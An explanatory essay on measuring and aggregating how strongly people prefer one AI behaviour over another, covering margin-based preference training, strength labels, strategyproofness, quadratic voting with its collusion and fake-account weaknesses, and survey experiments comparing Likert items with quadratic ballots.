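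In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, responses from a model trained this way beat responses from a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62.4% of comparisons. Training on the exact margins won 61.3%, and weighting the loss by those margins won only 53.7%, although earlier work had found weighting better than margins. When the researchers represented weak and strong preferences equally in the comparisons, the model classified about 80% of test pairs correctly, up from 71%, but its win rate fell to 57.8%. They suspect it learned the weak preferences at the expense of the strong ones. Language models supplied all the strength information and a reward model judged the responses, so the results don't show how reliably people can compare two preferences.

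An unclear prompt can make even a strong label unreliable. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore learn a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. One version subtracts the margin from the score gap and divides the result by the scale. For the pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3, a scale of 2 changes the result from −2 to −1 and lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. The target gap is still 3, but the pair has less effect on the model.

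With a correction for response length added, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 68% and 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on two sets of prompts, again judged by a reward model. These figures combine the effects of the margins, the scale and the length correction, so they don't show how much the strength labels contributed.

The scale is related to the sensitivity problem, because choices alone determine only the ratio of the gap to the scale. Khorasani and colleagues prove that known margins can in principle separate the two, but only when the margins can't be explained by giving each response a fixed number of points. For example, margins of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c leave the scale unknown, because giving a 2 points, b 1 point and c 0 points explains all three. If the margin for a over c were 3 instead, the scale could be determined. This is never possible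 with a single comparison, and most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses.

### What a single "strong or weak" answer can reveal

The theoretical results are more encouraging, though they assume that people report their strength of preference accurately. In *Voting with Preference Intensities*, Kahng, Latifian and Shah (2023) study a ballot on which voters rank the options and mark the places where their preference is especially strong. A voter can report liking *a* more than *b*, but *b* much more than *c*. They show that voting rules that ignore these marks can lose significant welfare, and they design near-optimal rules that use them. The marks still need a numerical value. In one of the paper's examples, a professor plans to choose a restaurant by Borda count, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places in each ranking. She could make the points drop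 more steeply at a mark, but she doesn't know how steeply.

*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same ballot in a model where voters and options are points in space, and voters are worse off the farther they are from the winning option. Distortion is the voters' total distance from the winner divided by the smallest total distance any option could give, in the worst case. When voters only rank the options, no rule that picks a winner without using chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. A preference counts as strong if the preferred option is closer by at least some fixed factor. If voters must mark every strong preference, the distortion can fall below 3, especially when each voter's first strong preference comes near the top of the ranking.

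If marking is optional, the guarantee returns to 3, because voters might not mark anything and a missing mark then carries no information. The marks voters do provide are still valuable, since ignoring them can multiply the loss by at least 2.8 with ten options and a factor of two. OpenAI's participants could flag a response as unacceptable, but an unflagged response is hard to interpret unless everyone had to consider the flag. Organizers who want strength labels should probably require an answer.

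*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (2019) reports that how strongly voters prefer one candidate can matter more than how they rank the candidates. If organizers know which voters are at least twice as close to one candidate as to the other, they can guarantee a distortion of 2 without knowing which candidate the more indifferent voters prefer.

One graded answer per person can also reveal how preferences vary across a population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights. A person's utility from a response is the weighted sum of its features. A plain comparison shows which of two responses has the higher utility, while a graded query tests whether the difference exceeds a threshold.

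Suppose one population is split evenly between people who strongly want religious jokes and people who strongly oppose them, and hardly anyone cares how long a response is. A second population is split the same way over length and hardly cares about the jokes. Plain comparisons could divide both populations evenly on both questions. A graded query about jokes would distinguish them, because half of the first population would report a strong preference for the jokes and almost nobody in the second would. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, for almost any threshold, provided organizers can ask enough people about every combination of features. Two plain comparisons per person would also be enough.

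Ge and colleagues also prove that one plain comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Their result is compatible with Shirali and colleagues' theorem that anonymous comparisons can't reveal this response, because Ge and colleagues add a requirement that the squares of each person's weights sum to 1. In their model, someone who cares unusually strongly about religious jokes must care less about other things, and nobody can care more than others about everything. They also use the same threshold for everyone, so "strong" has to mean the same thing to all participants. The theorems therefore assume a way of comparing people's preferences rather than providing one.

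### How far apart are the labels?

Even when everyone uses the labels in the same way, organizers have to decide how far apart to place them. Khorasani and colleagues space the margins equally by default, at 1, 2, 3 and so on. Liu and colleagues put "slightly better" at 75% in their suggested instructions but use 80% for the corresponding grade in their experiment. On the Bradley–Terry curve, 75% and 80% correspond to leads of 1.10 and 1.39, while 100% has no finite lead.

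Equal spacing is so common that people rarely notice it is a choice. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) measured its effects on the *Kandidattest*, a Danish website that matches voters with election candidates. Voters and candidates answer 29 questions with "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". The site codes the answers as if there were a neutral option in the middle and each option were one unit from the next. It then adds up the distances between a voter's answers and each candidate's, and recommends the closest candidate.

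Suppose a voter answers "agree" to everything. One candidate gives the same answers except for three "strongly agree"s, and another gives the same answers except for one "disagree". If the answer options are equally spaced, the first candidate is 3 units from the voter and the second is 2, so the site recommends the second. If "strongly agree" is only half a unit from "agree", the first candidate is 1.5 units away and becomes the better match.

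The site keeps no data on its users, so Knudsen and colleagues simulated voters by randomly altering real candidates' answers. Doubling the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree", and between "disagree" and "strongly disagree", changed the top candidate for 37.7% of simulated voters and the top party for 21.9%. Halving it changed them for 28.2% and 16.6%. Short distances favored candidates who take strong positions, and long ones favored moderates. They estimate that the spacing could shift between 4 and 13 of Denmark's 175 seats, but call these figures loose upper bounds. The percentages don't carry over to ratings of AI, because the site measures similarity between people and a consultation adds up support, but the choice of numbers is arbitrary in both.

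If organizers weight each of the 100 participants' answers by its label, B wins only when "much better" counts for more than one and a half times as much as "slightly better". Whether it should count for that much can't be determined from the labels. An option with more supporters overall and more strong supporters would win under any weights that count "much better" for more than "slightly better". Here A has more supporters but B has more strong ones, so the winner depends on the weights. Organizers can check for this by recalculating the result with several sets of weights, and should publish the range of results if the winner changes.

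### Much better for whom?

Like a slider rating, the label "much better" can reflect both the quality of the responses and what is at stake for the rater. The usual question, how much better one response is than the other, seems to be about quality.

A developer training a reward model may want labels that measure quality. If strength labels do measure quality, that would also explain why agreement among annotators was so useful on MultiPref, since people with very different interests can all see that a response is full of errors. But benchmark accuracy only measures whether a reward model picks the right response, so it can't show whether strength labels capture how much people care. Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between true and predicted utility gaps instead. They can calculate this exactly for synthetic data, but real datasets generally don't contain true utilities.

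A public consultation should therefore ask about quality and personal stakes separately. After participants say how much better a response is, organizers could ask how much it would bother them if the AI system gave the other one. The *Kandidattest* has a cruder version of this, in which users can double a question's weight by marking it as especially important. Separate questions would make clear whether each answer is about quality or personal stakes, but they would not put different people's answers on a common scale. They also wouldn't stop a participant who wants more influence from choosing the strongest label every time, because participants give up nothing by doing so.

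## How does quadratic voting work, and why does it put a price on strong votes?

Participants who know that strong answers count for more have a reason to exaggerate. If "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", honest answers from the 100 participants favor declining to joke about religion (behavior B) over making the jokes (behavior A) by 120 to 60. But the 60 supporters of A can also say "much better" without giving anything up, which changes the result to 180 to 120 for A. The 40 supporters of B have already chosen the strongest label, so they can't strengthen their answers in response. Once everyone reports the maximum, all answers have equal weight, and the outcome is the same as under majority rule.

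A longer rating scale raises the maximum rating but leaves people with the same incentive to exaggerate. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting*, an introduction by a group that promotes the method, describes this incentive in opinion polls, where respondents compete for attention and so have a reason to "shout". Quadratic voting discourages this by charging more for each additional vote. A participant may cast several votes on an issue, but v votes cost v squared dollars or credits, so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100.

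### Exaggeration in training

Annotators can exaggerate even when they only choose between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference, so an annotator can overstate a mild preference by choosing the same way every time. Whether this benefits the annotator depends on how the training method uses the answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods that estimate each annotator's utilities separately and then combine them. Neither method is strategyproof, so an annotator can get a better result by misreporting.

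In one of their examples, two annotators each value only one quality of a response, say accuracy for the first and warmth for the second. Response *a* has half a unit of each quality, while response *b* has three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. If both annotators are honest, *a* wins with a total utility of 1 against 0.75. If the first annotator answers as though warmth were a fault, *a*'s apparent total drops to 0.5 and *b* wins. The dishonest annotator gains 0.25 and the honest one loses 0.5.

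In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad, but methods that remove the incentive to lie can also produce a poor model. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* annotators, such a "strategyproof" method can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable average utility, which is 1% with 100 annotators. The proof treats training as an election and applies a classic theorem under which only two kinds of rule are strategyproof. One always follows the same voter, and the other only ever chooses between the same two options. Some populations do very badly under either. The 100 participants avoid this problem because they have only two options, and majority rule between two options is strategyproof.

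As a partial remedy, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each quality and train on the median weights. An annotator who is already above the median can't move the median by claiming to care even more. If the model can produce any mix of the qualities, annotators gain less from lying as they each label more examples, and the result approaches the best average as the number of annotators grows. The second guarantee depends on the median being close to the average, which isn't true of the 100 participants, whose median gap favors A by 1 while their average gap favors B by 0.6.

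Discarding information about strength removes the incentive to misreport. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a method is strategyproof if it records only which side each person takes on each query and extra support never hurts a side. They also show that ordinary RLHF approaches a rule of this kind as each annotator's choices become more consistent. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the two manipulable methods use estimated strengths rather than a count of sides.

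The drawback is that a majority can impose a weak preference on a minority with a strong one. A simple strategyproof rule lets a randomly chosen person decide. Among the 100 participants, that rule picks A 60% of the time and yields an expected total of 84 units, compared with 90 for a coin toss and 120 for always choosing B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can't guarantee any positive fraction of the best possible improvement over a coin toss.

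They found only limited losses in four datasets of human choices on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Small groups with strong preferences were not facing large majorities with weak ones, which suggests that the running example may be unusual. However, the researchers inferred the strength of each person's preferences from that person's choices, so they faced the same difficulty in telling strong preferences from high sensitivity.

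With more than two responses, even rankings can reward dishonesty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators have incentives to misreport their preferences when training implicitly follows a Borda count. For example, someone who wants their favorite response to win can rank its closest rival last, even if they think the rival is good.

### Charging for the harm to others

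Organizers can instead let people say how strongly they prefer a response and charge them for the effect on the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one annotator favors a response by 60% to 40%, while all the others favor the alternative by 80% to 20%. The aggregation rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each response and rescales the two to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the response this annotator favors gets a third. By claiming to favor it by about 87% to 13%, the annotator can raise the result to their true preference of 60%.

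The proposed solution charges each annotator for the loss that their report imposes on everyone else. It adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard tool of auction theory. In its original form, people state what each outcome is worth to them, and the outcome with the highest total wins. Suppose a unit of utility is worth a dollar to each of the 100 participants. If they are honest, B wins and nobody pays, because no single report changes the result. If one supporter of A claims a gain of $100, A's total rises to $159 and A wins. The other 99 people then get $59 of benefit instead of $120, so the exaggerator owes $61 for an outcome worth $1 to them.

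The mechanism fails if two supporters of A each claim $100. A would still win if either were absent, so neither owes anything. The mechanism also requires everyone to state a value for each outcome. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could deduct them from annotators' pay, but acknowledge that most training pipelines have no such charges.

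### Buying votes with money

Quadratic voting needs only a number of votes from each person and charges for every vote, whether or not it changes the result. Suppose that getting the preferred outcome is worth u dollars to a voter, and that each vote raises the chance of that outcome by q. A voter who buys v votes can expect a net gain of

q × u × v − v²

Another small fraction of a vote is worth buying as long as it brings in more than it costs. The benefit per vote is always qu, while the cost per additional vote is 2v and rises with the number already bought. The voter should stop when the two are equal, at

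v = qu/2

Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes. If q is 0.2, each of the sixty supporters of A buys 0.1 votes for 1 cent, and each of the forty supporters of B buys 0.3 votes for 9 cents. B wins by 12 votes to 6, which matches the two-to-one ratio of total utilities. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the extra votes would cost more than they are worth to the buyer.

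This works only with the square. If v votes cost v to the power c, a voter buys votes in proportion to u to the power 1/(c − 1), which equals u only when c is 2. Other prices give strong preferences too much or too little influence:

| Price of v votes | Votes bought by B's supporters, for each vote bought by A's | Totals if A's supporters buy 1 vote each |
|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 9 | B by 360 to 60 |
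| v² | 3 | B by 120 to 60 |
| v³ | 1.73 | B by 69 to 60 |
| v⁴ | 1.44 | A by 60 to 58 |

As the power in the cost formula increases, the numbers of votes people buy become more equal and the ballot approaches majority rule. As the power falls towards 1, the ballot approaches an auction in which whoever cares most decides.

### What the efficiency result assumes

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same estimate of q. If B's supporters think the chance that an extra vote will change the result is less than half of what A's supporters think it is, they buy fewer than 1.5 votes for each vote that A's supporters buy, and A wins.

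Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, treat the calculation as a heuristic and examine how voters would behave if each responded optimally to the others. They credit Theodore Groves and John Ledyard with first suggesting quadratic prices for collective decisions, and Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser with the first version of the heuristic. Its central assumption is that the chance that a vote matters is the same for every voter. They show that this is false, but that in a large electorate the chance is nearly the same for almost everyone, and the expected loss of utility compared with the best decision approaches zero.

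The model has two alternatives. Each voter's value is an amount of money, drawn independently from the same bounded distribution. Voters know the distribution and their own value, but not anyone else's. They act alone and maximize their expected benefit minus what they pay. A very close vote produces something between the two outcomes rather than a sudden switch, which simplifies the mathematics and might represent a recount or a negotiated compromise.

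How many votes people buy depends on whether the average value in the population is zero. If it is, people buy votes nearly in proportion to their values, and each person buys about half as many when the population is 16 times as large. If one side is favored on average, the total number of votes settles near a fixed figure however many people take part, and each person buys only a tiny fraction of a vote.

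This fixed total allows for what Lalley and Weyl call extremists, voters on the losing side whose value is so close to the limit that they may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. When the outcome switches sharply enough near a tie, such voters must be possible in equilibrium. The chance that the electorate contains one is roughly inversely proportional to its size, so they do little damage on average in a large population. The theorems give no minimum size, and a consultation with a few hundred participants may be too small.

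The result also measures value in money, so two people who care equally about an AI system's behavior will buy different numbers of votes if one can spare the money more easily.

### Equal credits

In 2017, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos proposed removing the influence of wealth by giving every voter the same number of credits to divide among several yes-or-no decisions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version in which votes can be positive or negative. Casting 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third uses 16 + 9 + 1 = 26 credits.

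Suppose a participant has a budget of C credits and thinks that an extra vote is equally likely to matter on every issue. On issue k, the extra vote is worth something in proportion to u_k, the participant's utility gap on that issue, and costs about 2v_k credits. If credits brought a better return on one issue than on another, the participant would move some across. At the best allocation, the ratio of u_k to v_k is therefore the same on every issue, so votes are proportional to utility gaps. Since the squares of the votes must add up to C, the number of votes on issue k is

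v_k = √C × u_k / √(u_1² + u_2² + … + u_n²)

for a ballot with n issues. At a flat price of one credit per vote, the participant would do best to put the whole budget on the issue with the largest gap. The rising price is what encourages people to spread their votes.

Suppose the 100 participants also vote on whether the AI system should answer questions about medicines in full or refer people to a doctor. The sixty who want the religious jokes prefer full answers by 3 units each, and the forty who oppose the jokes prefer referrals by 1 unit each. Everyone has 100 credits. Each participant has a gap of 3 on one issue and 1 on the other, so they spend 90 credits to cast 10 × 3/√10, or about 9.5, votes on the issue they care more about, and 10 credits to cast about 3.2 votes on the other.

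| Issue | Votes from the sixty | Votes from the forty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious jokes | 190 for making them | 379 for declining | The forty |
| Questions about medicines | 569 for full answers | 126 for referrals | The sixty |

Under majority rule, the sixty would win both decisions, for a total of 240 units. With credits, each group wins the decision that matters more to it, and the total rises to 300 because the forty gain 120 units on the jokes while the sixty lose only 60.

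### Relative intensity

If the forty cared three times as much about both issues, their gaps would be 9 and 3 instead of 3 and 1. The top and bottom of the formula would both triple, so the forty would cast exactly the same votes. Credits therefore measure how much a person cares about one issue compared with another (relative intensity), but not how much the person cares overall (absolute intensity).

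Giving everyone an equal budget can produce the wrong result, at least by the standard of total utility. Suppose the forty cared only a tenth as much about everything, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. They would still win the vote on jokes by 379 to 190, although declining would give them a total of only 12 units of utility and making the jokes would give the other sixty people 60 units. An equal budget in effect rescales everyone's utilities to have the same sum of squares, which is the condition Ge and colleagues imposed so that average utility could be recovered from comparisons. Whether organizers should choose that common scale is partly a moral question.

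Georgescu and colleagues argue that results for quadratic voting with money should carry over to credits in large populations, because each voter would spend so little that even a small budget would be enough. But voters who pay with money can keep what they don't spend, so they have a reason to buy fewer votes when little is at stake. Credits have no other use, so even someone who barely cares about the issues has no reason to save them.

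For the same reason, credits add nothing to a ballot with a single yes-or-no question. All 100 participants would spend their whole budgets and cast 10 votes each, and the side in favor of making the jokes would win 600 to 400. Georgescu and colleagues note that quadratic voting with one election and one credit is just one person, one vote. A bigger budget multiplies both sides' totals by the same number, so the result stays the same. Organizers who want credits to reveal how strongly people feel about religious jokes must also ask about something else participants care about.

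### Collusion

Each additional vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, so people can gain by trading votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025), which examines ways of dividing grant money, considers two voters who each care about a different project. With 100 credits each, they would normally each cast 10 votes for their own project. If both instead put 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14.1 votes, an increase by a factor of √2. The same trade among nine people with nine projects would triple the votes for every project.

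Opponents can also gain by agreeing not to cast votes that cancel out. In the two-issue example, one of the forty casts 9.5 votes against the jokes and one of the sixty casts 3.2 votes for them, a net 6.3 votes against. On medicines, the same two people produce a net 6.3 votes for full answers. They could get both results if the first cast 6.3 votes against the jokes, the second cast 6.3 votes for full answers, and neither voted on the other issue. Each would then spend 40 credits instead of 100. If each spent all 100 credits on their own priority, both net effects would rise to 10 votes.

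Georgescu and colleagues describe this cancellation and a second method, which works when people vote on the same side of an issue. Two voters can swap a vote on one issue for a vote on another, leaving the totals unchanged while at least one of them pays less and neither pays more. Georgescu and colleagues expect such trades to be available in almost every election because preferences differ enough in practice.

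People who trade this way act on how much they care, so the result isn't always bad, but it harms those outside the deal. If each of the forty opponents of the jokes paired up with one of the sixty supporters, the remaining twenty supporters would be outvoted 400 to about 63.

The usual reply is that secret ballots make such deals hard to enforce. Suppose one of the two voters with different projects breaks the agreement and puts all 100 credits on their own project. That project gets about 17.1 votes instead of 14.1, while the partner's project gets only 7.1. Both voters have this incentive to defect, and neither can check how the other voted if the system provides no proof. A secret ballot gives less protection against deals between friends who trust each other or people who share a cause.

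Another reply is that a coalition must be fairly large to spoil the outcome. Georgescu and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Weyl that found this, and they give the square root of the population as an example. In California that would be more than 6,000 people, who would struggle to coordinate. In a consultation with 1,000 participants it would be about 32, who could coordinate in a group chat.

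*DAO Decentralization* (2023) argues that quadratic voting can make bribery cheaper. It studies decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online bodies whose members usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Under quadratic voting, someone who wants 10 more votes can bribe one person to spend 100 credits or ten people to spend one credit each, and the ten may not ask for much in return. The effect depends on the community, because quadratic voting also makes small accounts more influential. Members who take the outcome seriously therefore have more reason to value their votes and may demand a higher price.

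### Fake accounts

One person with several accounts can collude without trusting anyone else. Splitting w credits evenly among n accounts gives each account √(w/n) votes, for a total of √(nw). With 100 credits, one account casts 10 votes, while four accounts cast 5 each, for a total of 20. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that an even split is always best. If one account had more credits than another, moving some across would add more votes than it removed.

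A fee for each account doesn't solve the problem. Suppose opening an account costs 1 credit. Someone with 100 credits gets the most votes by opening 50 accounts and spending the remaining 50 credits on one vote from each. Someone with 200 credits can get 100 votes the same way. Influence is again proportional to wealth, which the square root was meant to prevent, while honest people with a single account still pay a rising price for each additional vote. A higher fee reduces how many votes each credit buys, but votes remain proportional to credits.

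Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent completed votes in each of five DAOs. Under quadratic voting, splitting tokens across accounts multiplied an attacker's votes by between 1,172 and 4,039. They calculated that an attacker could win a vote with $300 million at stake in Uniswap, one of the five, for about $75,000. With a single account, the same money would buy less than half a percent of the votes needed.

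These figures apply to systems in which people bring their own tokens and can open as many accounts as they like. If a public consultation instead gives every account 100 credits, a person with four accounts gets 400 credits and can cast 40 votes, four times as many as with one account. This is a serious problem, but fake accounts would multiply a person's influence by the same factor in an ordinary poll. Quadratic voting adds a further weakness only if participants can transfer credits between accounts.

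In either case, the remedy is to verify that each participant is a different person. Bennett and colleagues point out that Lalley and Weyl's efficiency result assumes this. A consultation that recruits its participants individually can check their identities, which is much harder for an open website meant to let people remain anonymous.

### Which issues are on the ballot

With a fixed budget, adding an issue can change the result on all the others. Suppose the organizers also ask whether the AI system may play the role of a religious figure. The forty oppose this by 9 units each, and the sixty favor it by 1 unit each. The forty now spend most of their credits on the new issue and cast about 3.1 votes each on the jokes, down from 9.5. The side in favor of making the jokes now wins by 181 votes to 126, although nobody has changed their mind about them. The forty win the new issue by 377 to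 181.

An organizer who wanted the jokes to win could therefore add a question that draws the opposition's credits elsewhere. Georgescu and colleagues proved that quadratic voting is independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a new option doesn't change which of two existing options comes out ahead, provided that votes on the existing options stay the same. That condition doesn't hold when participants have already spent a fixed budget in full and must take votes from the existing options to vote for the new one.

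Participants could propose issues themselves, as they could propose statements in the exercise by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. This would reduce the organizers' control, but coordinated groups could still submit distracting questions. Organizers can also test how much the list mattered by removing one issue at a time and scaling up each person's remaining votes to use the full budget. If people vote in proportion to their utilities, this predicts how they would have voted without that issue. In the example, removing the new issue restores the original result of 379 to 190 against the jokes. If many results change in this test, they depend heavily on which issues were listed.

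### Filling in the ballot

Voters must also do arithmetic to divide a budget among their choices. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (Ford, 2018) discusses a simpler system in which each vote costs one unit. A voter who likes one candidate twice as much as another and has 10 votes must round the ideal split to 7 and 3. A budget of 100 allows 67 and 33, which is more accurate but harder to add up. Quadratic voting makes the arithmetic harder still because the cost is the square of the number of votes. With 100 credits, a participant who cares three times as much about the jokes as about medicines should cast about 9.5 and 3.2 votes. In whole numbers, 9 and 3 would leave 10 credits unspent, while 9 and 4 would use 97 credits but overstate the weaker preference.

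Software can do the arithmetic for participants. Ford proposes showing voting power as a virtual liquid that people pour into containers, so they choose proportions without seeing numbers. A quadratic version could let participants set the relative importance of each issue, then calculate the votes and credits.

The need to guess what other people will do is harder to remove. The credit formula assumes that a vote is equally likely to matter on every issue, but a participant who thinks an issue is already decided should spend less on it. Suppose both groups in the two-issue example correctly predict the results. The forty might put all their credits on the jokes and the sixty all theirs on medicines, because each group expects to win that issue. The outcome would be the same, but the tally would be 400 votes to 0 against the jokes and 600 to 0 for full answers about medicines. Organizers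 who read those totals as strengths of preference would conclude that nobody wanted the jokes, when 60 of the 100 participants did.

In elections with several options, Georgescu and colleagues show that a voter may sometimes do better by giving another option more votes than their favorite. If the voter guesses that their favorite has little chance, those credits can do more to help an acceptable rival defeat a worse one. Participants who want to say what matters to them may not think of this, and their ballots would then be easier to interpret but less effective than those of participants who vote strategically.

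## What have trials of quadratic voting found?

In theory, people with a fixed budget of credits will cast votes in proportion to how much they care about each issue. Nobody can observe how much a person cares, so researchers have mostly looked at whether people who cast many votes on an issue also give it money, time or attention. Most of the trials were about public policy, but one was about how an AI image generator should handle gender stereotypes.

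### Checking answers against behavior

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, ran the most direct test. In October 2018, they surveyed 3,551 US citizens about ten policies, such as gun control, a border wall and a $15 minimum wage. They randomly gave each person one of three questionnaires. The first used standard Likert items, which asked whether respondents favored or opposed each policy a great deal, moderately or a little. The second followed each of these items with a question about how important the issue was to the respondent personally, from "not at all" to "extremely". The third was a quadratic ballot, which gave respondents 100 credits to spend across the ten policies.

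All respondents then entered a lottery with 40 prizes of $100 and decided how much they would give, if they won, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them answered a follow-up survey, in which they could write to their senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They also chose how much money to give another respondent, and could change the amount after learning that this person had donated to support immigration and oppose gun control. Someone who wanted gun control more than they opposed the border wall had a reason to reduce the gift.

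To compare the questionnaires, the researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how much behavior differed between the two ends. The gap in donations between the strongest supporters and opponents of gun control was about $20 larger with the quadratic ballot than with Likert items alone. With importance items, it was about $7 larger.

The table shows the differences Cavaillé and colleagues found, in standard deviations of each behavior, with standard errors in brackets. A difference smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

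| Behavior | Importance items compared with Likert alone | Quadratic ballot compared with Likert alone | Quadratic ballot compared with importance items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation on gun control | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.59 (0.14) | 0.38 (0.14) |
| Donation on immigration | 0.19 (0.10) | 0.37 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.14) |
| Length of letter on abortion | 0.38 (0.17) | 0.68 (0.21) | 0.36 (0.22) |
| Length of letter on minimum wage | 0.08 (0.19) | 0.03 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.28) |
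| Cut in gift, in dollars | 0.39 (0.33) | 0.46 (0.34) | −0.06 (0.35) |
| Cut in gift, as a share | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.98 (0.37) | 0.49 (0.37) |

The quadratic ballot clearly did better than Likert items on both donations, the abortion letters and one of the two measures of the gift. Cavaillé and colleagues write that its coefficients were at least twice as large as the Likert ones on all four follow-up outcomes, but this is hard to reconcile with a difference of 0.03 on the minimum wage.

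A larger coefficient also doesn't necessarily mean that the ballot predicts people's behavior better overall. Many people choose the two ends of the Likert scale, but very few cast seven or more votes on one issue, so the ballot's coefficient reflects a difference between much rarer kinds of people. Suppose both measures run from 0 to 1. If Likert answers have a standard deviation of 0.35 and behavior rises by 1 standard deviation from one end of the scale to the other, the correlation between answers and behavior is 0.35. If votes have a standard deviation of 0.2, behavior could rise by 1.6 standard deviations and the correlation would still be slightly lower, at 0.32. The standard errors in the table tend to be larger for estimates that involve the quadratic ballot, as they would be if votes were tightly clustered. Cavaillé and colleagues conclude that the noise increased along with the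 signal.

The ballot's main advantage is therefore that it separates people who give the same answer on a Likert item. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for women and men on the Likert item, so the answers revealed little about who cared most. On the quadratic ballot, the proportion of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Similarly, people who had just had a child or planned to have one cast more votes for parental leave. This suggests that votes partly reflect personal stakes, which the label "much better" may fail to capture.

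Behavior is still an imperfect check on how much people care. Cavaillé and colleagues define preference intensity by how likely a person is to take action that takes money or effort, but two people who care equally may differ in how willing they are to give up $50 or write a letter. Cavaillé and colleagues also point out that two respondents who each spend 9 credits on a proposal may not care about it equally.

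### Importance items

Importance items are much simpler than a quadratic ballot, yet by the table's estimates they achieved about a third of its improvement over Likert items for gun donations, and about half for immigration donations and abortion letters. These shares are rough. In the main analysis, importance items did not differ significantly from Likert items alone on any of the six outcomes, although they did better in a joint test of the two donations (p = 0.005). The quadratic ballot did better than importance items in the same joint test (p = 0.004), but the difference between them on the four later outcomes could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

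The median respondent took about as long to answer the importance items as to complete the ballot. But the importance items didn't need the ballot's 90-second instruction video, and the researchers lost 4% of the data instead of 10%, partly because fewer people dropped out. Importance ratings also don't draw on a budget of credits, so an organizer can't lower one by adding another question that competes for them.

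Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that importance items may be enough for less politicized issues. On gun control or abortion, people may choose the strongest answer out of loyalty to their party, and a budget forces them to show which of those answers they mean most. Some questions about AI behavior, such as how long a response should be, presumably involve little party loyalty, but others, such as how an AI system should discuss abortion, involve a great deal.

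Organizers who use importance items must also decide how to combine them with the original answers. Cavaillé and colleagues multiplied the two, which works well for sorting people but is questionable for weighting them. Suppose the sixty participants who want the religious jokes answer 1 on both scales, and the forty who oppose them answer 3 on both. Either scale alone gives a total of 120 to 60 against the jokes, but multiplying the scales raises each opponent's weight from 3 to 9 and makes the total 360 to 60. The researchers reached the same conclusions about behavior when they combined the answers in other ways, but those methods could still produce different winners in a vote.

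The survey answers also didn't affect any decision, so respondents lacked the incentive to exaggerate that credits are meant to counter. The experiment therefore supports using importance items to learn what people care about, but it doesn't show that the items would be safe as voting weights.

### How people spend their credits

An earlier experiment recorded how people filled in the ballot. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed US registered voters in February 2016 about ten policies. They randomly assigned respondents to a seven-point Likert survey (1,095 people completed it), a quadratic ballot with 100 credits (1,048), or the Likert survey followed by the ballot (1,055).

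Likert answers often clustered at one or both ends of the scale, while votes formed something closer to a bell curve. Quarfoot and colleagues interpret this as moderation, and suggest that strong ideological divides may disappear when people have to make trade-offs. But the budget produces much of this pattern. With 100 credits and ten issues, the average squared vote can't exceed 10, so someone who spreads credits evenly can cast only about three votes on each issue.

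The answers from people who used both formats are more informative. Of these people, 13.1% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight of the ten Likert items. Only 7.2% cast three or more votes on that many issues, even though three votes on all ten would have taken only 90 credits. One respondent marked nearly everything as extremely important on the Likert survey, then put most of their credits on gun checks, the health care law, abortion and the war against ISIS.

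At the end, respondents could tick the issues on which they wanted information about how to take action. Strong answers led to requests at about the same rate under both methods. People asked for information on 42.3% of the policies they favored most strongly on the Likert scale, and on 42.8% of those to which they gave three or more favorable votes. For moderate answers, the figures were 23.5% and 23.4%. Among the strong votes, however, people who cast four or more asked for information more often than those who cast three. As with the donations, the ballot showed differences among people who had given the same answer on the Likert scale. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so this is weaker evidence than a donation.

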